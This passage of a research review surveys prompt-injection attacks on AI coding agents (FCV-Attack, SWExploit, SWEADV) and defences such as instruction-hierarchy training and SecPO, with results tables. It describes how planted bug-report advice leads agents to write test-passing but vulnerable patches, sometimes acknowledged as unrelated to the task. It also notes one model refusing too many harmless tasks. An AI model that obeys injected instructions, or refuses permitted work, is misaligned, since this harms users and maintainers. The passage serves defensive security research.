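If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request. A lower-ranking instruction still applies if it doesn't conflict with anything above it.

That last part is a problem for software repair. In the exchange-rate example, the maintainer asked for a bug fix and said nothing about the server check. A patch that fixes the bug and removes the check does what both the maintainer and the stranger asked, so the rule as written allows it. Blocking the attack would require either a higher-ranking instruction that forbids unrequested changes or a model that has learned that tool output has no authority.

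Guo and colleagues train the hierarchy into a model as follows:

1. They prepare simple tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction, a gap for a lower-ranking message and a short program that grades the response. The instruction might require valid JSON, a standard data format, or forbid the model to reveal a password.
2. A separate attacker model writes a message for the gap that is meant to make the trained model break the high-ranking instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the trained model, sees the grade and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts.
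3. The trained model responds several times to the final message. The program grades the responses, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.
4. The process repeats with new tasks. The attacker model never changes, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them on an improving opponent.

The training also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't score well by refusing everything. It includes some ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other skills.

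This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The trained model also reached the top score on OpenAI's internal test of fixed injections against agents. Its scores on science and mathematics barely changed, but its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent.

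The training set may lack an important kind of conflict, in which two goals compete. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goals from the constraints on how to achieve them. They found no examples of conflicting goals in the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA. When they trained two small open models on such examples, the models followed the hierarchy better on tasks not seen in training. An injection that tells a coding agent to abandon a bug fix and do another job would create this kind of conflict.

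### Adversarial training with SecPO

Adversarial training exposes a model to strong attacks in the hope that it will also resist attacks it has never seen. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a new training objective. It puts all untrusted text in a separate, labelled field and trains the model to ignore any instructions there.

Their starting point was Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on pairs of responses. The good response answers the user's request, and the bad response obeys the injection. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. To keep the model from losing its other skills, DPO measures this change against the original, undefended model. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the original, training tries to increase this margin:

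DPO margin = β × [log(π(good | injected) / π(bad | injected)) − log(π₀(good | injected) / π₀(bad | injected))]

Here "injected" means that the input contains the attack, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The original model handles injected inputs badly, so it sets a low standard.

Chen, Peng and colleagues instead consider an ideal model. It would respond to an injected input as if the injection weren't there, and it would respond to a clean input exactly as the original model does. Its response to an injected input would therefore match the original model's response to the clean version, which is easy to obtain because the researchers planted the injection themselves. SecPO uses that as the standard:

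SecPO margin = β × [log(π(good | injected) / π(bad | injected)) − log(π₀(good | clean) / π₀(bad | clean))]

Suppose the original model is 100 times more likely to give the bad response when the input contains the injection, and 100 times more likely to give the good response when it doesn't. Partway through training, the new model is equally likely to give either response. This is already a hundredfold improvement by DPO's standard, but it still falls short of SecPO's by a factor of 100, so SecPO training pushes harder on this example.

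The adversarial part supplies stronger injections:

1. The researchers take a request with an accompanying document and plant an unrelated instruction in the document.
2. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the injection, and the model in training responds to each.
3. A judge model scores how far each response followed the injection. The best version goes into the next round, along with the judge's suggestions for improving it.
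4. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest injection becomes a training example with one good and one bad response.
5. The researchers update the model using the SecPO margin and continue with the next batch of requests.

They ran this search in full on a small Llama model, which took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections they had saved, without searching for new ones. None of the training examples involved an agent using tools, but the resistance carried over to agents:

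| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with saved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks (949 cases) | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case (80 cases) | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, fixed attacks in 12 areas (1,838 cases) | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The first three rows give the attack success rate (ASR). Testing only with fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an attacker with 800 tries succeeded almost as often against it as against the original model.

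Both parts of the method reduced successful attacks. In a separate test of instruction following, an adaptive attack succeeded in 93.7 percent of cases with Meta-SecAlign, 60.9 percent after the researchers added the stronger injections, and 13.3 percent after they also replaced DPO with SecPO.

The attacks that still worked resemble the exchange-rate example. Chen, Peng and colleagues examined the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench and seven on AgentDojo, and found that they often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. A README falsely claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a file that used an outdated, insecure hash function. The agent repaired the environment and also created and ran the file.

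In 75 of the 140 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only that would have noticed nothing wrong. SecPO was also less effective when the injection was close in meaning to the user's task. Such attacks succeeded in 12.3 percent of 481 cases, compared with about 6 percent of the rest. Against the original model, the same 481 attacks had succeeded 58.8 percent of the time.

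SecPO assumes that the agent knows which text to trust and never needs to follow instructions in the rest, which isn't true of a repair agent working from a stranger's bug report. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that the problem of reliably following only the instructions consistent with the user's request is still unsolved. They also expect attacks that contain no instructions, such as a false bug report that leads the agent to conclude it should install the attacker's package.

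### Model size within one family

Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids many of the training differences that complicate other comparisons. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared five Qwen-2.5 models on 480 synthetic prompts, in which an injection replaced harmless data. *RepoGuardBench* tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a version specialised for programming, on 94 software repair tasks with injections in places such as issues, code comments, test logs and rules files. It measured how often the model proposed the unsafe action, whether or not the action took effect.

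| Parameters | Yu and colleagues: ASR on synthetic prompts | *RepoGuardBench*: unsafe action proposed during repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 32.1% | not tested |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 37.1% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 47.0% | 58% |
| 14 billion | 42.5% | 83% |

On the synthetic prompts, ASR rose unevenly up to 7 billion parameters and then fell. That fall doesn't establish that the largest model was safer. Yu and colleagues compressed that model to four bits per parameter, which may have affected the result, and a difference of 4.5 points on 480 prompts could also be chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, had an ASR of 27.1 percent, 20 points below the Qwen model of nearly the same size and a bigger difference than any between the Qwen models.

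*RepoGuardBench* found a much steeper rise, and the number of unsafe actions that took effect rose with it. The difference in tasks may explain why. Many of the synthetic injections asked only for specific text, which even a tiny model can produce, but a repair agent has to navigate a repository and use tools before it can do anything unsafe. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may rarely get that far, so its score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that it resisted the injections.

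The scaffold still limited the damage. Under a strict sandbox, only 2.1 percent of attacks achieved their goal, mostly by using a rules file to make the agent delete tests. The sandbox allowed or blocked actions based on file path, and an agent may have good reasons to edit test files.

### Why size is not generation

Models of different sizes in one generation, like the four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, have similar training. A new generation can have different training data, more training in tool use and new defences against injection, and its models may not be larger.

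Changes in training can greatly affect a model's vulnerability without changing its size. GPT-5-Mini had the same number of parameters before and after its instruction-hierarchy training. SecPO cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 81.3 to 8.8 percent. Chen, Peng and colleagues say this matches GPT-5.5, which they estimate is over a hundred times the size.

### What each argument predicts for new releases

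If greater capability mainly helps attackers, ASR should rise with each release, especially for attacks that take many steps, then rise more slowly once models can complete nearly everything an attacker asks. Removing the server check in the exchange-rate library takes only a small edit, so good repair agents can probably already complete nearly all attacks of this kind. Any further increase in ASR for these attacks would then have to come from models accepting more of the injected instructions.

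If training against injections matters more, ASR should fall when a developer introduces or improves that training, whatever the model's size. Trends in ASR should also differ between developers, because they don't all train in the same way. ASR should fall most for attacks that resemble the training examples, and less for adaptive attacks and task-aligned injections. Some of the improvement may come at the expense of useful work. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0 percent of the harmless tasks in one agent benchmark, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.5, largely because Opus refused too often.

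Both arguments could be right about different attacks. A new model might resist almost every injection in AgentDojo and still remove a security check when a comment presents the removal as part of the fix. Tests that reuse well-known attacks would then show steady progress across generations, while the risk in software repair stayed the same or grew.

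## Test-passing but insecure patches from four models and three agents

Peng and colleagues tested task-aligned injections by adding a few lines of advice to the end of real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, then giving them to a coding agent. The advice reads like a suggestion from a helpful developer, but an agent that follows it will add a security weakness to the code. They call this FCV-Attack, after the "functionally correct yet vulnerable" patches it is designed to produce. An attack counts as a success only if the patch passes the project's tests and contains the specific weakness the attacker asked for.

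The attacker can post or edit text in an issue but knows nothing about the model or scaffold that will process it. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Peng and colleagues also describe a developer innocently copying contaminated text from a website or tutorial into an issue. The agent reads the same text in both cases, so one experiment covers both.

### The models, scaffolds and weaknesses

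Two of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Moonshot's Kimi K2, have open weights. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, are proprietary. Each model ran in three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. SWE-agent adds tools for working in a repository, and OpenHands also lets the model browse the web.

The attacks targeted four weaknesses:

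- CWE-538, exposed information: the program writes sensitive data to a file, such as a log, that the wrong people can read.
- CWE-79, cross-site scripting: a web page displays a user's text without making it safe, so the text can run as a script in someone else's browser.
- CWE-89, SQL injection: the program builds a database command out of a user's text, which lets the user change the command.
- CWE-94, code injection: the program runs a user's text as code.

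For each combination of model and scaffold, the experiment had four steps:

1. The agent attempts a sample of issues without any injection. Peng and colleagues keep only the issues that it resolves.
2. They add the advice for one weakness to each of these issues, and the agent starts again from the beginning.
3. They run the SWE-bench tests on the new patch.
4. Qwen3-Coder judges whether the patch contains the targeted weakness. It sees up to 50 lines of code on either side of each change and returns a verdict of vulnerable, safe or uncertain.

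The first step left between 54 and 328 issues for each combination of model and agent. The proprietary models have the smallest sets because they started with 100 or 200 issues, compared with 200 or 500 for the open models.

### Results for exposed information

The attack worked best for CWE-538. Each entry in the table is an attack success rate (ASR), which is Pass@1 multiplied by the share of correct patches that contain the weakness. All figures are percentages.

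| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.2 × 67.6 = 52.2 | 91.5 × 61.5 = 56.3 | 77.8 × 71.4 = 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.5 × 32.5 = 24.5 | 75.8 × 66.0 = 50.0 | 81.5 × 50.0 = 40.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 76.5 × 50.9 = 38.9 | 74.0 × 28.6 = 21.2 | 71.2 × 38.5 = 27.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 63.2 × 23.6 = 15.0 | 73.2 × 58.8 = 43.0 | 79.0 × 21.7 = 17.1 |

With Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, for example, 91.5 percent of the attacked runs fixed the bug, and 61.5 percent of those fixes exposed information. On the original issues, no more than 5.6 percent of correct patches from any combination of model and agent had this weakness.

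Sonnet 4 had the highest ASR in every scaffold, averaging 54.7 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for Qwen3-Coder. Its skill at fixing bugs explains little of its lead. If it had fixed bugs only as often as Qwen3-Coder did, its ASR would still have been about 48 percent, because two-thirds of its correct patches contained the weakness, compared with about one-third of Qwen3-Coder's.

The individual figures are less precise than the decimals suggest. For example, Sonnet 4's 55.6 percent in OpenHands is 30 of 54 patches, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 42 to 68 percent.

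Pass@1 is also hard to interpret here. Each agent had already resolved every issue in its set, but it fixed only 63 to 92 percent of them in the attacked runs. Part of this drop is probably unrelated to the attack. If an agent can fix a certain bug half the time, the bug enters the set whenever the first run succeeds, and the second run will still fail half the time.

Peng and colleagues attribute the high ASR to how ordinary the request looks. Agents often add log messages while debugging, so advice to log more seems harmless. Running a user's text as code, by contrast, is a well-known danger that models learn in training to avoid.

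Exposed information may also be the hardest of the four weaknesses to judge from a patch. A log message is dangerous only if it contains something sensitive and unauthorized people can read the log, but the judge, Qwen3-Coder, has only the patch and the code around it. A stricter or more lenient judge might classify many of these patches differently.

### Does following instructions better make a model easier to attack?

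Averaged over all four weaknesses and three scaffolds, the ASR was 14.0 percent for Sonnet 4 and 13.7 percent for GPT-5 mini, higher than for either open model. Peng and colleagues describe these two as the most capable models in the study and suggest that models better at following instructions are also more likely to follow malicious ones.

Trad and colleagues suggest the same about Claude Opus 4.5, which produced insecure, test-passing patches for 85.4 percent of 206 malicious issues. But they had selected issues that had already fooled three other models.

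The averages for Sonnet 4 depend almost entirely on CWE-538:

| Model | ASR, all four weaknesses | ASR, CWE-538 only | ASR, other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 54.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.7% | 38.4% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.5% | 29.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8.3% | 25.0% | 2.7% |

Without CWE-538, Sonnet 4 goes from the highest ASR to the lowest, at 0.5 percent (three successful attacks in 651 runs). The judge found the same three weaknesses six times in Sonnet 4's patches for the original issues, so the injections gave the attacker no detectable advantage. Sonnet 4 fixed more than 81 percent of the bugs in each of these tests, so failed repairs don't explain its low ASR.

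That doesn't prove that Sonnet 4 ignored the advice. An agent could follow a stranger's suggestion to add web page output but make the user's text safe first. This would avoid creating the weakness, so the ASR would be the same as if the agent had ignored the suggestion.

GPT-5 mini has the highest ASR for the other three weaknesses, but more than half of its total comes from one test, in which 17 of 62 cross-site scripting attacks succeeded against it in SWE-agent. Without that test, its average falls to 2.7 percent, level with Qwen3-Coder.

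Testing the argument about instruction-following also requires a measure of model capability, and the closest one in the study is the share of issues each model resolved without an injection. Averaged across scaffolds, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each resolved 57 percent, Qwen3-Coder 55 percent and Kimi K2 49 percent. These differences are small, and some of the failures were crashes in the test environment. Across the 12 combinations of model and scaffold, those that resolved more issues tended to have a higher ASR for CWE-538 (correlation 0.51), but with so few combinations this could be chance.

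The results better fit a narrower version of the claim, that Sonnet 4 may be more willing than the other models to act on a suggestion that looks harmless, and better at recognising one that is plainly dangerous. Chen, He and colleagues' stricter test supports this only weakly. When the injected request would have let outsiders run operating-system commands, at most 1 percent of Sonnet 4's patches counted as vulnerable. Four models are too few to establish either version.

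Peng and colleagues tested six other weaknesses on the two open models in Mini-SWE-Agent. The highest ASR was 7.7 percent, for passwords or keys written directly into the code. CWE-200, another form of information exposure, had an ASR of 1.3 percent with Qwen3-Coder and 1.0 percent with Kimi K2, far below the 15.0 and 38.9 percent for CWE-538 in the same scaffold. The models were therefore not equally prone to every form of information exposure, and the main attack seems to succeed because it requests logging.

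### Differences between scaffolds

SWE-agent had the highest average ASR, at 14.7 percent, followed by Mini-SWE-Agent at 10.4 percent and OpenHands at 9.7 percent. Excluding CWE-538, SWE-agent still had the highest average, at 5.4 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for Mini-SWE-Agent and 1.2 percent for OpenHands.

These averages hide large differences between models. For CWE-538, Qwen3-Coder's ASR rose from 15.0 percent in Mini-SWE-Agent to 43.0 percent in SWE-agent, while Kimi K2's fell from 38.9 to 21.2 percent. Which of these two models looks more vulnerable therefore depends on the scaffold. Sonnet 4's ASR hardly changed between scaffolds.

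Some of these shifts may come from differences in the issues, because each combination of model and agent has its own set. But the 28-point difference between Qwen3-Coder's results in two scaffolds is almost as large as the 30-point gap between its average and Sonnet 4's. Researchers who changed the model and the scaffold at once, a practice Rombaut criticises, could mistake a difference between scaffolds for a trend between model generations.

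### Replaying a clean run

An injection might work by distracting the agent early on, so that it opens the wrong files or makes a bad plan. Peng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2 in Mini-SWE-Agent:

1. They record the agent's work on the original issue and stop just before its first edit.
2. They build a new prompt that contains the issue with the injection, followed by the recorded steps.
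3. The model continues from there on its own.

When the model began to edit, the record contained only sensible work on the bug, but the attack still succeeded about as often. For CWE-538, replaying the clean steps lowered Kimi K2's attack success rate from 54.2 to 47.5 percent and raised Qwen3-Coder's from 19.0 to 25.0 percent. Kimi K2's rate fell because it fixed fewer bugs; the share of its correct patches with the weakness stayed at 64 percent.

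Results for the other weaknesses were less uniform. Kimi K2's ASR for cross-site scripting fell from 10.0 to 2.5 percent, while Qwen3-Coder's rose from 6.0 to 10.7 percent.

Peng and colleagues attribute the result to contamination of the model's key-value cache, which stores the results of processing earlier parts of the prompt. They conclude that monitoring an agent's visible behaviour can't be enough, because the damage occurs before the agent acts. They acknowledge that they did not examine the model's internal representations.

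A simpler explanation is that the advice is still in the prompt when the model starts to edit, as it is in the Codex loop, so it could affect the edit without having misled the model earlier.

One run reproduced at length in the paper also counts against the conclusion about monitoring. The bug concerned file permissions in Django, a Python framework for building websites, and the added advice asked for a web page to show user data. After fixing the bug, the agent wrote that the extra request "seems unrelated to the main issue" but that it should do it anyway. It then spent many steps finding and changing a page, and listed the change in its final summary. A monitor that checked only the steps before the first edit would have missed this, but one that read the rest of the log could have caught it.

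The agent changed a page in Django's own tests, so the edit would not have endangered websites built with Django. A patch can technically contain a weakness without exposing the software's users.

### Task length

In Mini-SWE-Agent, Peng and colleagues found that the share of correct patches with a weakness generally fell as the number of calls to the model rose. This was true for all four models, most clearly Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. They had expected longer runs to produce more insecure patches, since the agent has more opportunities to make an unsafe edit. SWE-bench Verified includes human estimates of how long each bug would take to fix, and the vulnerable share also fell as those estimates rose, though less sharply.

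They suggest that agents take insecure shortcuts on easy bugs, while hard bugs leave fewer ways to write a working patch. Advice near the start of the prompt may also have less influence after a long run. The results can't separate these explanations, because short and long runs also involved different bugs.

If the number of steps itself matters, greater efficiency could make a newer model more vulnerable, because a model that fixes the same bug in fewer steps would start editing sooner after reading the advice.

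### A general safety instruction

The simplest defence is to ask the agent to be careful. Peng and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt that told it to avoid bugs and risky patterns and to keep things secure and private. They tested this on the two open models in Mini-SWE-Agent, with these ASRs for CWE-538:

| Model | Injection only | Injection and safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.0% | 17.9% |
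| Kimi K2 | 54.2% | 43.3% |

The percentages are based on samples of 84 issues for Qwen3-Coder and 120 for Kimi K2. The instruction reduced successful attacks from 16 to 15 for Qwen3-Coder and from 65 to 52 for Kimi K2.

Qwen3-Coder's ASR, the share of its correct patches with the weakness, fell from 32.0 to 25.4 percent. But the number of insecure patches barely changed, because the share of bugs the model fixed rose from about 60 to 70 percent.

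The choice of issues affected the ASR as much as the safety instruction did. The same attack on Kimi K2 in the same scaffold had an ASR of 38.9 percent in the main experiment, 15 points lower than in this smaller sample. The safety instruction lowered the ASR by 11 points.

The instruction roughly halved Kimi K2's ASR for code injection, from 15.8 to 8.3 percent. Qwen3-Coder's rose from 1.2 to 3.6 percent, a difference of only two patches.

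The instruction worked much better against weaknesses that no attacker had asked for. On the original issues, Qwen3-Coder's patches exposed information in 9.5 percent of runs without the instruction and 1.2 percent with it. A general reminder may prevent a careless mistake, but it gives the agent no reason to distrust a specific suggestion in the issue.

General warnings also only partly protect newer models from writing insecure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a related situation with no attacker, where agents write new code in a project that already contains insecure code. The agents copied some of the insecure patterns, and general security hints reduced the copying but did not stop it. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the weakness they had introduced in 69.9 percent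 of cases on average.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The original study can't show a trend across model generations because its four models came out within a few months of one another in 2025, and none is the successor of another.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the original study, partially replicated it on newer models in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Using the CWE-538 attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they found the weakness in 19.2 percent of correct patches, slightly below the lowest rate among the 12 combinations in 2025. The agent resolved 62.6 percent of the issues, so the ASR was about 12 percent. The 2025 study didn't test an earlier DeepSeek model, so this result doesn't show whether the series has improved.

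They also tested defences that are more specific than a general safety instruction. Their own method works as follows:

1. After each task, a judge model checks whether the agent did something harmful.
2. If it did, another call to a model turns the failure into a written rule about what to look for and how to respond.
3. Before each later task, the software selects the most relevant rules and adds them to the system prompt. The agent's model itself never changes.

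This reduced the share of correct patches that contained the weakness from 19.2 to 2.9 percent, while the share of issues resolved rose to 68.8 percent. Llama Guard 3, a general filter for harmful content, did not help, and 20.4 percent of correct patches were still vulnerable. The learned rules probably benefit from the fact that Peng and colleagues use the same advice for a given weakness in every issue, so a rule based on the first successful attack should also apply to the rest.

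Le and colleagues left two other 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of this comparison because attacks on the undefended versions already succeeded so rarely that defences could hardly be compared. In 2025 an earlier generation of Kimi K3, Kimi K2, put the weakness into 29 to 51 percent of its correct patches, depending on the scaffold, so a fall to almost zero would be a large improvement.

However, their statement covers a group of benchmarks, including several for jailbreaking, and they give no separate figure for Kimi K3 on this attack. The statement also applies only to fixed attacks. In a separate jailbreaking test where the attacker could revise each attempt, 28.1 percent of attacks on Kimi K3 succeeded. Developers may also have trained their models against the advice used in FCV-Attack, which has been public since October 2025, just as they may have trained them against AgentDojo's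 attacks.

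## The same repair models under an older and a newer set of attacks

A model that resists older attacks may still be vulnerable to newer ones. Trad and colleagues tested this for software repair by running three models in the same scaffold against two sets of malicious issues. The older set is based on SWExploit, an attack from September 2025, and the newer one is SWEADV, which they built and published in September 2026. The attack success rate (ASR) was roughly two to three times as high on the newer set.

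### SWExploit

SWExploit, by Chen, He and colleagues, rewrites a real bug report so that an agent fixes the bug and also adds a weakness. False evidence in the report, such as an invented error message, makes the extra code look necessary. The planted code runs only when the program receives a particular input, so the project's tests don't trigger it. The attack is adaptive because a helper model revises the report up to ten times in response to the agent's patches.

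The experiments covered five models and three scaffolds, using bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. When the attack aimed to add a weakness that lets outsiders run operating-system commands, 69 to 83 percent of all patches contained it, as did 71 to 91 percent of the patches that passed the tests. In one configuration, leaving out the revisions lowered the attack success rate from 77 to 53 percent.

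Three of the models were successive releases of Claude Sonnet. The last column below is the product of the two before it:

| Scaffold | Model | Correct patches | Correct patches with the weakness | Vulnerable correct patches, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 75% | 13% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 80% | 33% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 78% | 37% |
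| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 82% | 13% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32% | 82% | 26% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 87% | 39% |

A correct patch from Sonnet 4 was only slightly more likely to contain the weakness than one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Sonnet 4 produced about three times as many vulnerable correct patches, because it fixed about three times as many bugs. A stricter measure, the share of patches that Chen, He and colleagues could exploit with their test inputs, shows no clear trend. In Mini-SWE-Agent, that share was 42, 13 and 49 percent for the three releases.

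Newer models also write better attacks. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mini-SWE-Agent succeeded 77 percent of the time when the helper model was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 89 percent of the time when it was Sonnet 4. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in general tool use. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 76 percent of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote them, and in 34 percent when Gemini 4 Argon did.

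### SWEADV

SWEADV has 750 malicious issues, made from 150 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each task appears five times, once for each kind of attack: running commands, loading untrusted data unsafely, writing files to places the attacker chooses, overloading the program, and protecting sensitive values with a weak hash function.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the issues. Each one keeps the original bug report's purpose and presents the vulnerable code as routine maintenance. Trad and colleagues then gave each issue to a proxy agent, Mini-SWE-Agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the issue if the agent's patch contained and called the planted code. Otherwise, the issue-writing model received feedback and tried again. The finished issues are the same for every model tested, whereas SWExploit tailors its text to each agent.

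### Results on both sets

The older set in this comparison has 100 SWE-bench Lite tasks, each with the same five kinds of attack, for a total of 500 issues. SWEADV has 750. All three models ran in Mini-SWE-Agent. Unlike the ASR, the injection success rate also counts vulnerable patches that fail the tests. The last column is the ASR divided by the fix rate.

| Model | Attack set | Fix rate | Injection success rate | ASR | Correct patches that are vulnerable |
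|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | Older | 95.6% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 20% |
| GPT-5-Mini | SWEADV | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Older | 94.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWEADV | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | Older | 94.6% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R | SWEADV | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

The attack success rate understates the difference between the two sets. The models fixed fewer bugs in SWEADV than in the older set, which limited how many vulnerable patches could pass the tests. Among correct patches, the vulnerable share was about three to four times as high in SWEADV as in the older set.

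The ranking of the models also changed, so which one looks safest depends on the attack set. GPT-5-Mini went from the lowest injection success rate on the older set to the highest on SWEADV, while DeepSeek-R went from the highest to the lowest.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 85.4 percent, but it was tested only on the 206 SWEADV issues that had succeeded against all three of these models. Its ASR on the full set would have been 23 percent if all the other issues had failed against it, and 96 percent if they had all succeeded. We therefore can't tell from this result whether Opus 4.5 is more or less vulnerable than the other three.

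### How fair the comparison is

The bugs in SWEADV are much harder than those in the older set. Without an attack, GPT-5-Mini fixed 55.3 percent of the bugs in SWEADV and 96.0 percent of those in the older set. The older set is probably not typical of SWE-bench Lite, since no agent in the SWExploit study fixed more than 53 percent of that benchmark. Trad and colleagues chose tasks for which released material covered all five kinds of attack, which may have favoured easy bugs. The difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain SWEADV's higher ASR, because failed repairs lower the ASR and the FCV-Attack study found somewhat fewer vulnerable patches on harder bugs.

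A bigger problem is that the older set may be weaker than the original SWExploit attacks. Chen, He and colleagues had released the malicious issues for only one of the five kinds of attack, running commands. Trad and colleagues reconstructed the other four by replacing the request for vulnerable code and keeping the rest of the text. They don't describe revising the reconstructed issues in response to an agent's patches, which is an important part of SWExploit. In the original study, at least 71 percent of correct patches were vulnerable, compared with 20 to 28 percent in Trad and colleagues' study. The models and most of the weaknesses were different, but the missing revisions probably account for some of the drop.

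Attacks often do worse when a later study uses them as a baseline, perhaps because researchers have less reason to perfect a rival's attack than their own. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 malicious bug reports, with aims ranging from undoing security fixes to wasting developers' time. Of these, 46 succeeded against SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4. When Chen, He and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for SWExploit, only 7 percent of patches from the same model and scaffold were vulnerable. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the adapted attack had to work inside a real bug report and meet a different test of success.

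SWEADV also relied on advantages that some real attackers would lack. All its issues had already worked on a proxy agent in the same scaffold as the main test. An attacker could test issues this way if the scaffold were freely available, but the ASR would probably be lower for untested issues. Trad and colleagues also used the correct fix to identify which function each malicious request should target, while an attacker writing about an unfixed bug would have to guess.

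Code planted by a successful SWEADV attack may also be hard to exploit. It takes its input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the program runs, and someone who can change them may already have considerable control over the machine.

The experiment shows that measured vulnerability can depend far more on which attacks are used than on which of these three models is tested. It doesn't show how much attackers improved between 2025 and 2026, because the two sets also differ in their bugs and in how much work went into adapting the attacks.

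### Newer models as detectors

A maintainer could use another model to screen issues before passing them to a coding agent. Trad and colleagues gave four models a mix of harmless and malicious issues, with a prompt that listed warning signs such as invented functions and weakened checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 98.5 percent of the older set correctly, but 66.0 percent of the newer set, SWEADV. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 62.2 and 61.1 percent, so the newer model's lead shrank from 36 points on the older set to 5 on SWEADV.

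Accuracy depends on the mixture of harmless and malicious examples. Trad and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of malicious examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Together, the two scores imply that five out of six issues in both sets were malicious, so a detector that flagged every issue would have been 83 percent accurate. They also make it possible to calculate the share of malicious examples that each detector caught:

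| Detector | What it examined | Accuracy, older set | Accuracy, SWEADV | Caught, older set | Caught, SWEADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, guided | Issue | 98.5% | 66.0% | 99% | 60% |
| Bandit | Patch | 52.2% | 29.3% | 13% | 11% |
| Semgrep | Patch | 64.4% | 49.5% | 35% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Patch and scanner results | 71.4% | 55.2% | 58% | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Issue, patch and scanner results | 98.1% | 75.8% | 99% | 70% |

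Bandit and Semgrep are static analysis tools, which scan code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Their accuracy was much lower on SWEADV than on the older set, but they caught almost the same share of vulnerable patches in both. Accuracy fell because about 80 percent of the SWEADV patches were vulnerable, compared with about half in the older set, so the vulnerable patches that the tools missed made up a larger share of the total.

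Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, caught a smaller share of the newer attacks, even when it could compare the patch with the issue. Trad and colleagues examined 600 malicious cases that the four models missed even with all this information. In 359, the model treated the request as an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent.

Detection was also unreliable in the earlier study by Przymus and colleagues. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 24 of the 51 malicious reports, and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 12. The CodeQL scanner flagged none of the resulting patches. GitHub Copilot's reviews raised security concerns about 30 patches, but mostly in comments that Copilot marked as low-confidence or attached to individual files. Generating a malicious report cost about $0.0003, roughly a ninth of the cost of checking one with o4-mini.

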